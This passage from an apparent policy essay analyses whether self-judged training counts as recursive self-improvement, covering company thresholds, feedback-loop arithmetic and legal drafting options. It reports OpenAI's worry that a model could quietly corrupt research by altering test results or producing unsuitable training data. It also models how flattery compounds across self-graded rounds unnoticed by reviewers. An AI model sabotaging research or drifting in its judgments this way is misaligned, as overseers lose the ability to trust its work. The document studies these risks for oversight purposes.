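| Pace, in normal years per year | 1.00 | 1.08 | 2.08 |

In the first phase, nothing is attributable to AI.

AI's contribution in the second phase can be measured in at least three defensible ways. AI supplies 100% of the labels. It accounts for 0.08 of the 1.08 years of progress, or about 7%, because the company would have made the rest with human labels. It might account for none of the progress in Anthropic's sense, because people devised the method and the models took over the work of annotators, who do neither research nor engineering. Only the second and third measures matter for a threshold based on pace, and both are small.

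Even the 8% is generous, because it assumes that self-judging adds a further 20% to efficiency every year. If self-judged models are instead always 20% better than models with human labels would have been, the first such model gets a one-off lift. After that, each model is again nine times its predecessor and the pace returns to 1.00, since a better training method raises the pace permanently only if the method itself keeps improving.

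In the third phase, the pace is 1.08 years higher than in the first. Extra computing power explains 0.13 of that increase, and AI explains the other 0.95. But there is no single correct way to divide the 0.95 between self-judging and the AI researchers, because the contribution of self-judging depends on whether we add it before or after them. Suppose AI researchers working with human labels would have achieved an efficiency gain of 18×. Then self-judging contributes 0.08 if we add it first and 0.13 if we add it last, because the AI researchers make better use of it than people did.

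On these figures, whether the company's pace of 2.08 crosses Anthropic's threshold depends on the baseline, which is the fastest extended progress without significant AI contributions. If self-judged training counts as such a contribution, the second phase is excluded from the baseline, the normal pace is 1.00 and the threshold is 2.00, which the company seems to have crossed. If it doesn't count, the second phase is the fastest normal period on record, at 1.083 before rounding, and the threshold rises to 2.17, above the company's pace.

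A company that regards self-judging as ordinary training needs a bigger speed-up before its own precautions apply, so the classification can matter after all. The effect is small here because the hypothetical gain from self-judging is small. It would be larger if self-judging had contributed more, which is slightly perverse because that is when one would want the threshold to be sensitive.

If we treat the first phase as equivalent to 2024, OpenAI's Critical speed-up would require a pace of 5 by this measure, and the same company is far below that. Under Google DeepMind's acceleration level, the third phase would surely count as substantial, but the second would not.

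### More work is not the same as more progress

Companies can measure how much work AI does more easily than they can measure the effect of that work. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), OpenAI's research organisation logged 3.1 workdays of effort by AI agents for every eight hours of human labour. In June 2026, the agents' effort was still below the human total. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August.

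OpenAI's research was not necessarily going three or four times as fast. The agents rarely did high-level planning, and OpenAI expects the tasks that are hard to automate to hold progress back as they take up more of researchers' time. Suppose agents do 80% of the work ten times faster and the other 20% takes as long as before. The whole job then takes $0.2 + 0.8/10 = 0.28$ of the original time, so it goes about 3.6 times as fast. However fast the agents get at their 80%, the whole job can't go more than five times as fast. Experiments also need computing power, which OpenAI names as another possible limit. Anthropic notes in a footnote to its policy that doubling researchers' productivity does not necessarily double the rate of progress.

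Training on a model's own judgments has the same problem in an extreme form. Wu and colleagues' model made hundreds of thousands of judgments in a round, but the progress from that round is only how much the next model improved.

### OpenAI's two verdicts

OpenAI has applied its definition to two recent models, including GPT-6 Astra. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September, concludes that Astra does not reach High for self-improvement. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that Astra was the company's first model for which other models played a significant role in supervising training. "Supervise" could mean grading answers or monitoring the run. In either case, AI's large role in making Astra did not place it at High, because OpenAI was assessing what Astra could contribute to later research.

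It did this with five tests, none of which measures the pace of progress directly:

- finding the causes of 41 real bugs in OpenAI's research experiments, each of which had taken experienced researchers hours or days
- writing fast low-level programs for OpenAI's own chips
- cutting the time needed to train a small language model from scratch
- improving an existing small model by further training
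- entering machine learning competitions.

Astra scored 78.05% on the first test, or 32 of the 41 bugs. OpenAI calls this a meaningful improvement but says it is still below the level that would indicate High capability.

The fourth test comes closest to self-rewarding training. An agent gets a small open model, one graphics processor and five hours. It has to choose the data and the training method itself, and its score is

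$$\text{score} = \frac{S_{\text{trial}} - S_{\text{base}}}{S_{\text{instruct}} - S_{\text{base}}}$$

where $S_{\text{base}}$ is the small model's benchmark result before training, $S_{\text{trial}}$ its result afterwards and $S_{\text{instruct}}$ the result of a version that its developers had trained to follow instructions. Scores below 0 count as 0, and scores above 1 count as 1. With invented results of 20%, 50% and 60%, the agent would score 0.75.

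The agent can choose self-rewarding training. If the small model then improves, the agent gets credit for choosing and running the method well, the same credit it would get for an equal improvement using human-written examples. The small model gets no credit for self-improvement, even though it did all the grading. This seems the right way to assign credit in a test of automated research.

The verdict changed ten weeks later, when OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes its conclusion that GPT-6.2 Astra meets the High threshold for self-improvement, while the lighter GPT-6.2 Sol doesn't. Astra is the first model OpenAI has released at that level. Mowshowitz doesn't think the five tests give a great picture, but he considers them good enough when combined with experience from internal use. He also points out a huge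 jump on the third test, which involves training a small model faster.

A High rating doesn't require a halt. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reported that before OpenAI let more of its staff use the model for coding, it examined the model's behaviour, isolated its research environments more strictly and built a central system called Control Room that can stop a model's tasks.

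One danger that OpenAI associates with the High level does involve the training signal. In the passages Mowshowitz quotes, the company worries that a model could corrupt research that later decisions rely on, for instance by altering test results or producing unsuitable training data. The corrupted work might look ordinary and cause no immediate harm. A model that grades its successor's answers is well placed to do this, deliberately or not. Self-judged training can therefore matter a great deal to the safeguards for a High model, even though it doesn't qualify a model as High.

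All of this is still OpenAI's assessment of its own work. According to the critical post on OpenAI's red line, self-improvement was the only tracked category in the earlier GPT-5.5 system card with no outside evaluators. Biology and cybersecurity had several.

### Has progress doubled?

Anthropic has said that it may be about to meet its own definition. In November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found that the pace of progress had roughly doubled. If that holds for overall capabilities, it matches the first part of Anthropic's definition. It doesn't establish the second part, because AI researchers are only one possible cause of a faster pace.

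Anthropic used to trail OpenAI on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, but its best model is now level with GPT-6.2 Astra. Mowshowitz sees at least some chance that the change in Anthropic's trend line is an artefact of the company catching up in capabilities and resources, and of a shift in its focus. A company that is catching up can move faster than the frontier for a while without help from AI, partly because others have already shown what works. Anthropic's comparison with its own past wouldn't distinguish this from a speedup caused by AI, though its attribution clause should.

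The index may also be too coarse. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol score very close together on OpenAI's version of it, yet OpenAI rates only one of them High for self-improvement. Overall capability evidently differs from usefulness for AI research, so a threshold based on overall capability could miss a change in that usefulness for some time.

For a cleaner test, the company could give two similar teams the same computing power, let only one use the newest models, and compare their results after some months. That would be expensive, and few companies would willingly slow down half their researchers. In the invented example, AI's contribution was clear only because the example specified what would have happened without AI.

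### When a loop sustains itself

Doubled progress doesn't mean that the feedback loop can keep itself going. A simple model shows the difference. Suppose that outside inputs, such as new computing power and new staff, produce one unit of progress a year, and that each unit of progress speeds up research enough to produce a further $f$ units. The total is

$$1 + f + f^2 + f^3 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-f} \qquad \text{for } f < 1$$

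If $f = 0.5$, progress doubles and then stays at that pace. If $f = 0.8$, it goes five times as fast, which is the speed-up in OpenAI's Critical threshold. Progress would continue without outside inputs only if $f$ reached 1, when each improvement would be enough to produce the next. A company whose pace had doubled through feedback alone would therefore have to double $f$ to reach that point, while one at five times the pace would have to raise it by only a quarter.

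The model assumes that $f$ stays constant, but $f$ probably changes. It rises as AI takes over more of the research and falls as the easy ideas run out. Anthropic's clause about "even greater acceleration" is essentially about which of these effects is larger.

The writer Ramez Naam argued against a runaway loop of AI self-improvement in 2014, long before anyone had data. He supposed that the effort of designing an intelligence grows with the square of how intelligent it is. He calculated that an AI twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it could then design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself, since $\sqrt{2}/2 \approx 0.7$.

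The 70% figure depends on the odd assumption that a team can normally build only something as intelligent as itself, even though this team has just built something twice as intelligent. If we start from that success and still assume that effort grows with the square of intelligence, the second machine is about 2.8 times as intelligent as the team and the third about 3.4 times. The gains keep shrinking, and no machine ever exceeds four times the team's intelligence. A milder form of Naam's conclusion therefore holds, in which the loop works for a while and then levels off. It would avoid this only if the effort required grew in proportion to intelligence or more slowly.

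No one knows whether effort grows with the square. Naam's calculation also leaves out growth in computing power and treats intelligence as a single quantity, though the gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol gives some reason to doubt that it is one.

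## Whether a restriction should cover this kind of training

A feedback loop that eventually levels off can still do harm before it does, so lawmakers may have to decide about self-judged training before anyone knows how far its gains go. The case for covering it in a restriction on RSI has four premises:

- The loop removes human judgment from the signal that trains the model.
- Errors in the model's values can then compound from round to round without anyone noticing.
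- Self-judging is a component of full RSI.
- A definition narrow enough to leave it out invites evasion.

### Closed loops

*Dangers of Closed-Loop AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, presents much of this argument in terms of control theory. An open-loop system, like a toaster on a timer, acts without reacting to the results, while a closed-loop system, like a thermostat, measures the results and adjusts. If an open-loop paperclip machine makes too few paperclips, a person has to improve it and can ask whether more paperclips are a good idea, whereas a closed-loop machine can improve itself without anyone asking that question.

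The post proposes to restrict AI that can change its own behaviour without a training process that has a human in the loop. It then suggests a moratorium on autonomous systems, especially AIs that people use to "either improve themselves or train other AIs". The first restriction would probably allow the published self-rewarding experiments, because they were training processes with people involved. The moratorium would probably cover them, because each version of the model produces grades used to train the next.

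A comment under the post defines a closed loop more precisely, as one in which an *evaluation* of the output goes back into the system. That includes a model that learns from its own grades but not a chatbot that rereads its own last reply.

Closed loops aren't dangerous in themselves, though. According to another comment, factories have used closed-loop control with neural networks since the mid-1990s, with limits on how far and how fast the controller may change anything. A thermostat works because the heater can't alter the thermometer. In self-rewarding training, the model's way of judging its own outputs changes every round, which is a better reason for concern than the loop being closed.

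The post lists five problems with its own proposal. One is that anyone can build a closed loop by joining two open ones, which is roughly what happens when a model that only grades answers is combined with a program that only adjusts weights. Another is that people will keep improving open-loop AIs, which can still become dangerous. Despite these problems, the post estimates that a moratorium would make humanity perhaps 20% safer, though this number is a guess with no derivation.

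### Testing the case for coverage

Some human judgment remains in the training signal, since people wrote Yuan and colleagues' marking scheme and human rankings helped teach the model to judge. People don't read every answer in ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback either. But the loop does remove *fresh* human judgment of the model's current answers. This weaker premise seems true, and it is reason enough to take the next one seriously.

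National Law Review's *When AI Runs Itself* relays a warning from an AI company that misalignment could compound with each generation until humans lose control. For self-rewarding training, the arithmetic is fairly simple. Suppose 10% of a model's answers flatter the user, and the judge gives flattering answers a small extra reward $b$. In the idealised solution behind DPO, each round multiplies the odds of a flattering answer by $k = \exp(b/\beta)$, where $\beta$ sets how strongly training ties the new version to the old one. After $n$ rounds, the share $p_n$ of flattering answers satisfies

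$$\frac{p_n}{1-p_n} = k^n \cdot \frac{p_0}{1-p_0}$$

With $p_0 = 0.1$ and $k = 1.5$, the share is 14% after one round, 46% after five and 86% after ten. A reviewer who read 200 answers from the starting model and 200 from the first round could easily miss the change, since a gap of four points is well within chance. After five rounds, the same reviewer would be very unlikely to miss it if they compared the new version with the starting model. A reviewer who always compares a version with the one before it would see a series of modest changes.

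The numbers are invented, but something similar happened with answer length in Zhou and colleagues' experiment. The researchers noticed because length is easy to measure. Flattery is harder to measure, and a slight tendency to ignore security flaws would be harder still. A comment on the closed-loop post describes a related problem, in which a system that checks its own training data accepts a falsehood and then filters out the texts that would correct it.

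However, an error compounds only if the *judge* shares it. If the model sometimes flatters but its judge marks flattery down, $k$ is below 1 and the loop removes the flaw. Self-judging can therefore improve a model's values as well as corrupt them. *What do people mean by “recursive self-improvement”?* claims that an AI that modifies itself runs no risk of misalignment, because it creates no successor. That looks wrong for any system whose standards can shift during the modification, as they can in self-rewarding training.

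Self-judging is a component of full RSI, but that alone is weak grounds for restricting it, since the same is true of electricity. A stronger claim would be that full RSI can't work without self-judging. An automated researcher could rely on benchmarks and code tests for a long time, as A-Evolve-Training did, but it would probably need its own judgment for questions that no test can settle.

Jonathan Zittrain, a professor of law and computer science at Harvard, describes the worrying version of self-improvement in the Harvard Gazette's *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?* (2026). He says that if each AI also refines the definition of "better", its descendants a few generations later might be quite different from the AIs before them. He adds that this also shows how hard it is to start such a process. Supporters of covering this kind of training tend to rely on his first point,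 and opponents on his second.

Whether leaving out self-judging invites evasion depends on the rule's purpose, so drafters have to choose that purpose before deciding which substitutions count as loopholes. Suppose a company replaces the model's own grades with those of a frozen outside model. If lawmakers fear runaway feedback, the company has complied, because the judge no longer improves along with the model it grades. If they fear the loss of human judgment, the change doesn't address their concern, because a model still does the grading.

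### The case against

Opponents can reply that training on a model's own judgments is routine, that its gains have been bounded, that safety training depends on it, and that a ban would be costly and hard to enforce.

Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, distinguishes weak from strong recursion, which helps in stating the argument from routine. He works at OpenAI, which has an obvious interest in the outcome, though he writes in a personal capacity. *Weak recursion* is when a technology is an important input to making more and better versions of itself. For example, smiths used iron to make iron, and railways carried the materials for more railways. *Strong recursion* is when a technology can autonomously plan and carry out the development of its successor. Ball thinks this has never happened. He wants the law to keep people in real control of AI development, but he opposes a ban on using AI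 as an input.

Ball takes METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled as good evidence of weak recursion. The finding concerned well-specified tasks, and he suspects that people still do most of the specifying.

Self-rewarding training as published is weak recursion, since people planned it and carried it out. But a model that grades its own answers supplies part of the standard as well as part of the labour, whereas a smith's iron hammer had no influence on what counted as good iron. Ball distinguishes systems by who directs the work, so a process can be weak in his sense and still lose its human standard.

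### From weak to strong by degrees

The obvious reply to Ball is that weak recursion can become strong recursion through a series of steps that each seem like a small extension of the last, with no clear line between the two. A company could let the model do the grading this year and write the marking scheme next year. After that, it could let the model choose the requests, then decide when to stop, and finally decide what to train.

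Several writers describe RSI in this way. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, denies that it starts at any one moment, but finds it useful to talk about a point where it has clearly begun in earnest and people are less and less involved. invertedpassion (2026), in *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement*, gives an example. AI companies buy thousands of simulated work environments and train their models in them. A human expert designs the task and success criteria for each environment, but AI agents can now help with every part of the process, including interviewing the expert.

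Naam estimates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the loop would have to be roughly 5–10 times stronger just to sustain itself. In a simple model where each unit of progress produces a further $f$ units, that estimate puts $f$ between 0.1 and 0.2.

METR's figures suggest a stronger loop. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of Anthropic's acceleration to AI, with substantial uncertainty. If the pace has gone from 1 to 2 and AI explains 0.8 of the increase, the pace without AI would be 1.2. Then $f = 1 - 1.2/2 = 0.4$, and the loop would have to be only 2.5 times stronger. The gap between this figure and Naam's is large, though Naam may define the loop differently and neither figure is reliable enough to base a law on.

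The "by degrees" reply is right that there is no natural boundary, but a law can still draw one, as speed limits do. Grading and directing research are separate jobs, which is a bigger problem for supporters of coverage. A company could reach strong recursion through agents that plan experiments and read benchmark results, while people or fixed tests supply every grade. A restriction on self-grading wouldn't slow that company down. So the reply supports monitoring who directs the research more than restricting this kind of training.

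### Small gains and high costs

Published loops that train models on their own written judgments have run for only a few rounds, and improvement levelled off in many of them. Other attempts to use AI to improve AI have also had modest results. Cornell computer scientist John Thickstun said in the CityNews story that researchers such as OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy have tried for years to get models to train and improve new ones, with minor improvements but no big creative leaps. Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) find in the RAND paper *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors.

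"Disclosed" is an important word there, because companies don't publish everything. Past limits are also weak evidence about stronger judges.

Opponents of a restriction also face a tension if they argue both that self-judged training achieves little and that banning it would be ruinous. They need to explain where the harm would come from. The best answer is probably that self-judging replaces expensive human labels and supports safety work, so it can be valuable without making a model much more capable.

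How far does safety work depend on it? Ball writes that every frontier company's safety strategy relies on AI for tasks such as monitoring agents and studying how models work inside. Business Standard's *Recursive self-improvement explained* reports a striking example from Anthropic, in which the problem was whether a weaker model could reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers made modest progress in about a week. AI agents came close to solving it in more than 800 cumulative hours. (Two people working a normal week put in about 80 hours, so the comparison isn't an even one.)

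None of this safety work requires a model to be trained on its own grades. Monitoring isn't training, the agents worked on a problem that people had set, and even the AI comparisons in Constitutional AI came from a model with fixed weights. Safety is therefore a strong argument against a general ban on AI improving AI, but a much weaker one against a narrow ban on judges that change along with the model. A narrow ban would still affect some safety training, including the first stage of Constitutional AI, where the model learns from its own revisions.

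### The exchange over *A Narrow Path*

The burden of such a restriction was already in dispute in October 2024, when ControlAI published *A Narrow Path* with its condition "No AIs improving AIs". A critic who liked other parts of the plan objected that any line between major and minor contributions would be either too restrictive to implement or too weak to be useful. The plan let a language model write trivial functions, and the critic would have called a function that searches for good training settings trivial, even though it directly helps to improve a model. Companies would also have extraordinary incentives to test the limits of the condition, because it interferes with their main business. The critic thought other measures could deal better with malicious developers, and preferred a plan based on testing whether people can control a model.

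The team behind the plan asked whether the critic still found the condition too onerous after reading the policy that enforces it, which applies only to "found systems", whose weights come from mathematical optimization. The policy therefore leaves most harmless software alone and covers a very small subset of AI activities. A commenter later in the thread asked whether nearly all useful AI systems, such as ChatGPT, are found systems, and said that the condition is still fairly onerous if they are.

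The last point seems right. The definition excludes a great deal of ordinary software, but it still covers programmers who use language models, and they were the critic's concern. For self-rewarding training, the objection about cost remains, but the objection about vagueness mostly disappears because supplying every label is plainly a major contribution.

A restriction would also be hard to enforce, because an inspector can't tell from the finished weights who graded the answers and would need records from inside the company. Institute for Progress' *Preparing for Automated AI R&D* recommends that the US government coordinate the building of a fully verifiable data center, fund research on verification and develop its own means of monitoring computing power. An enforcer would want these tools from the first day, but they are still only plans. METR did get access inside Anthropic, but Salvaggio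 notes that Anthropic redacted the evidence METR found most useful, saying it might help other companies. An inspector might therefore be able to verify much that the public could not.

### What the definition has to separate

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a nonprofit that works on emerging security risks, has started to look for a workable line. It announced the project in August in *IST Launches Initiative for Managing the Risks from Recursive Self-Improvement (RSI)* (2026), with an initial grant of $875,000 and the Future of Life Institute as partner. According to the announcement, there are no agreed signals for when self-improvement should lead to closer monitoring, coordinated action or a pause. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, the project's director, Krystal Jackson, asks how to tell routine AI development from true RSI and which configurations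 call for stronger safeguards.

The word "configurations" is promising because it suggests looking at how a company has arranged a loop rather than whether a technique is on a list. The definition in the Institute for Security and Technology's (IST's) *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* shows how hard such a rule is to write. It describes a system that becomes able to improve its "architecture, training process, or underlying code", becomes meaningfully more capable, and uses the improved version to improve further. Self-rewarding training has the loop, but it changes the weights, which the definition covers only if "architecture" or "code" includes them. On the same page, IST also promises monitoring for systems that can "modify their own behavior", a description that fits self-rewarding training far more easily.

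*Defining Technologies of our Time* (Adams, Bogen and colleagues, 2026), a handbook from the policy programme Aspen Digital, traces how legal definitions of AI derive from one another and how a few words can change a law's reach. One influential early definition is in the US defence authorization act for 2019. Part of it covers artificial systems that perform tasks in unpredictable circumstances without significant human oversight, *or* that can learn from experience and improve when exposed to data. The words after "or" describe nearly all machine learning, so a restriction that used them to define self-improving AI would also apply to spam filters.

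American drafters can also rely less on agencies to resolve unclear wording. Courts used to defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, until the Supreme Court ended the practice in its 2024 *Loper Bright* decision. The court accepted that Congress may still expressly authorise an agency to define a term, so Adams and colleagues slightly overstate the change when they conclude that legislators must now get definitions right themselves because they can no longer leave the job to agencies. A bill could, for instance, direct NIST to define "review". If the bill leaves the word unclear and doesn't say who defines it, a judge will decide what it means.

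### Ten rounds on a frontier model

To compare the drafting options, suppose a company runs ten self-rewarding rounds on a frontier model. In each round, the model writes four answers to each of 100,000 requests, grades every answer three times and learns from the best and worst. People wrote the grading scheme and the script, and they examine the model after the fifth and tenth rounds.

| Option | Does it catch the ten rounds? | What it misses | What an inspector could verify |
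|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on the method | Yes, along with every small experiment | A different model as judge, or an agent that improves AI in other ways | Which model graded the answers, from code and logs |
| Ban with an exemption for human-anchored signals | Only if the human labels are too few or too old | Errors that people make too | The labels, their dates and the judge's agreement with them |
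| Compute or capability floor | Yes, if it counts the whole model | Small models, and small ones that are unusually capable if the floor is compute | Computing power, from usage records; capability, by testing |
| Reporting duty | Yes, but it stops nothing | False or incomplete reports | Whether the report matches the logs |
| Trigger on unreviewed rounds | Yes, if it allows fewer than five rounds between reviews | One enormous round, or a careless review | When each round and review took place, and who did the review |

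A ban on training models on their own judgments is the simplest restriction to state, but someone still has to define a "judgment". The definition might or might not include a majority vote or a model's confidence in its own answer, both of which researchers already use as rewards. *recursive self improvement is three different things* argues that "recursive self-improvement" covers at least three processes, which differ in how easily outsiders can observe them. The ban wouldn't cover one of these, improving the software around a model without changing its weights.

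The company could comply by paying people to grade the answers. Grading 400,000 answers at five minutes each takes about 33,000 hours a round. At $50 an hour, ten rounds cost roughly $17 million. Unlike a frontier company, a university group couldn't afford that, so the ban would most restrict the people whose experiments are least dangerous. Paying people also doesn't help with answers they judge badly, such as very long proofs.

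An exemption for human-anchored signals is attractive because it focuses the restriction on the loss of fresh human judgment, but its scope depends on how "anchored" is defined. If human rankings collected before the loop begins are enough, the exemption covers Yuan and colleagues' method and almost any method modeled on it. A better rule would require people to compare new answers in every round and check that the judge's rankings still match theirs.

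The sample has to be large enough to detect a decline in the judge's accuracy. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, the judge's agreement with people fell by 3.6 percentage points between the second round and the fourth. With 500 fresh comparisons a round, the difference between two rounds has a standard error of about 3 points, so the company could easily miss such a fall. With 2,000, the standard error is about 1.5 points. At five minutes each, 2,000 comparisons take about 170 hours a round, or about half a percent of the time needed to grade everything by hand. This is a modest amount of work for catching a judge that has started to drift, though it won't catch flaws that people also like, which may well include flattery.

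A compute floor can fail in a way that is easy to overlook. Suppose the model uses 100 billion parameters for each token. Writing and grading the answers might take 1.64 billion tokens a round, at about two operations per parameter. Training on the chosen pairs might take another 120 million, at about eight operations, counting the reference model. The ten rounds then need

$$10 \times \big(2 \times 10^{11} \times 1.64 \times 10^{9} + 8 \times 10^{11} \times 1.2 \times 10^{8}\big) \approx 4 \times 10^{21}$$

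operations, less than a two-thousandth of the $10^{25}$ that several proposals use. A floor that counts only the self-rewarding run would miss it completely. A floor that counts everything that went into the model would catch it, and would still leave the university group alone. The wording should therefore refer to the model's cumulative training. A capability floor avoids this problem, but the company would have to test the model during the run to know whether the floor applies yet.

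A reporting duty is the least demanding option and would fill a gap. Sarma and colleagues point out that no systematic reporting exists on how much of the research AI has automated, how much computing power goes to experiments that AI directs, or how far improvements trace back to AI-generated ideas. Reporting these things would help track automated research but would barely capture the ten rounds, because people had the idea and directed the experiment. A report would also have to state which model supplied the labels, how often the judge changed, and how the results compared with tests that the model didn't grade.

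Reporting is also the option with the most potential support. Ball favours audits and published disclosures of serious incidents. Kumari (2026) reports in *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested that voluntary safety frameworks may have to become mandatory standards, possibly with third-party auditors. Neither Ball nor Pachocki has endorsed reporting on training signals specifically, and companies may well resist reports that reveal how they train their models.

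A trigger based on the number of unreviewed training rounds most directly addresses the danger of compounding errors. If the limit were three, the developer would have to pause after every third round until people had examined the model. But a round can be any size, so the developer could evade the limit by running one very large round, and some methods update the model continuously, without rounds. A limit on how far the model may move from the last version that people reviewed would be harder to evade. The developer can estimate that distance by comparing the probabilities the two versions assign to the same answers, though the estimate could miss a large change in behaviour on a few rare requests.

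Review can also be a formality. Thomas Cao, a professor of technology policy at Tufts University, warns in Cybernews' *AI builds its own successors* that engineers can become "rubber stamps" when they can't check the work of AI agents in time. He suggests measuring oversight by how long engineers take to notice a problem and recognise how serious it is. An inspector could do this by planting a fault in a version and timing the reviewers. National Law Review proposes named human supervisors, as financial regulation requires for automated systems, so the inspector would at least know whom to ask.

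For the company in the example, the best combination is probably a reporting duty and a review trigger, both limited to models above a cumulative compute floor. They would apply whether the judge was the model itself, an older checkpoint or another company's model, so the company would gain little by switching judges. They would not prevent a determined company from training a dangerous system, and someone who thinks full RSI is months away may reasonably find them too weak. But that person should want a limit on automated research as a whole, since a ban on self-grading would not cover most of it.

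A broad definition does little harm in a reporting duty, where the worst result is unnecessary paperwork, but it can do much more if a later bill copies it into a criminal ban. Adams and colleagues found that drafters often reuse definitions wholesale, even in laws with very different goals. The 2019 defence act expressly limited its definition of AI to one section, yet later laws adopt that definition unchanged more often than any other.
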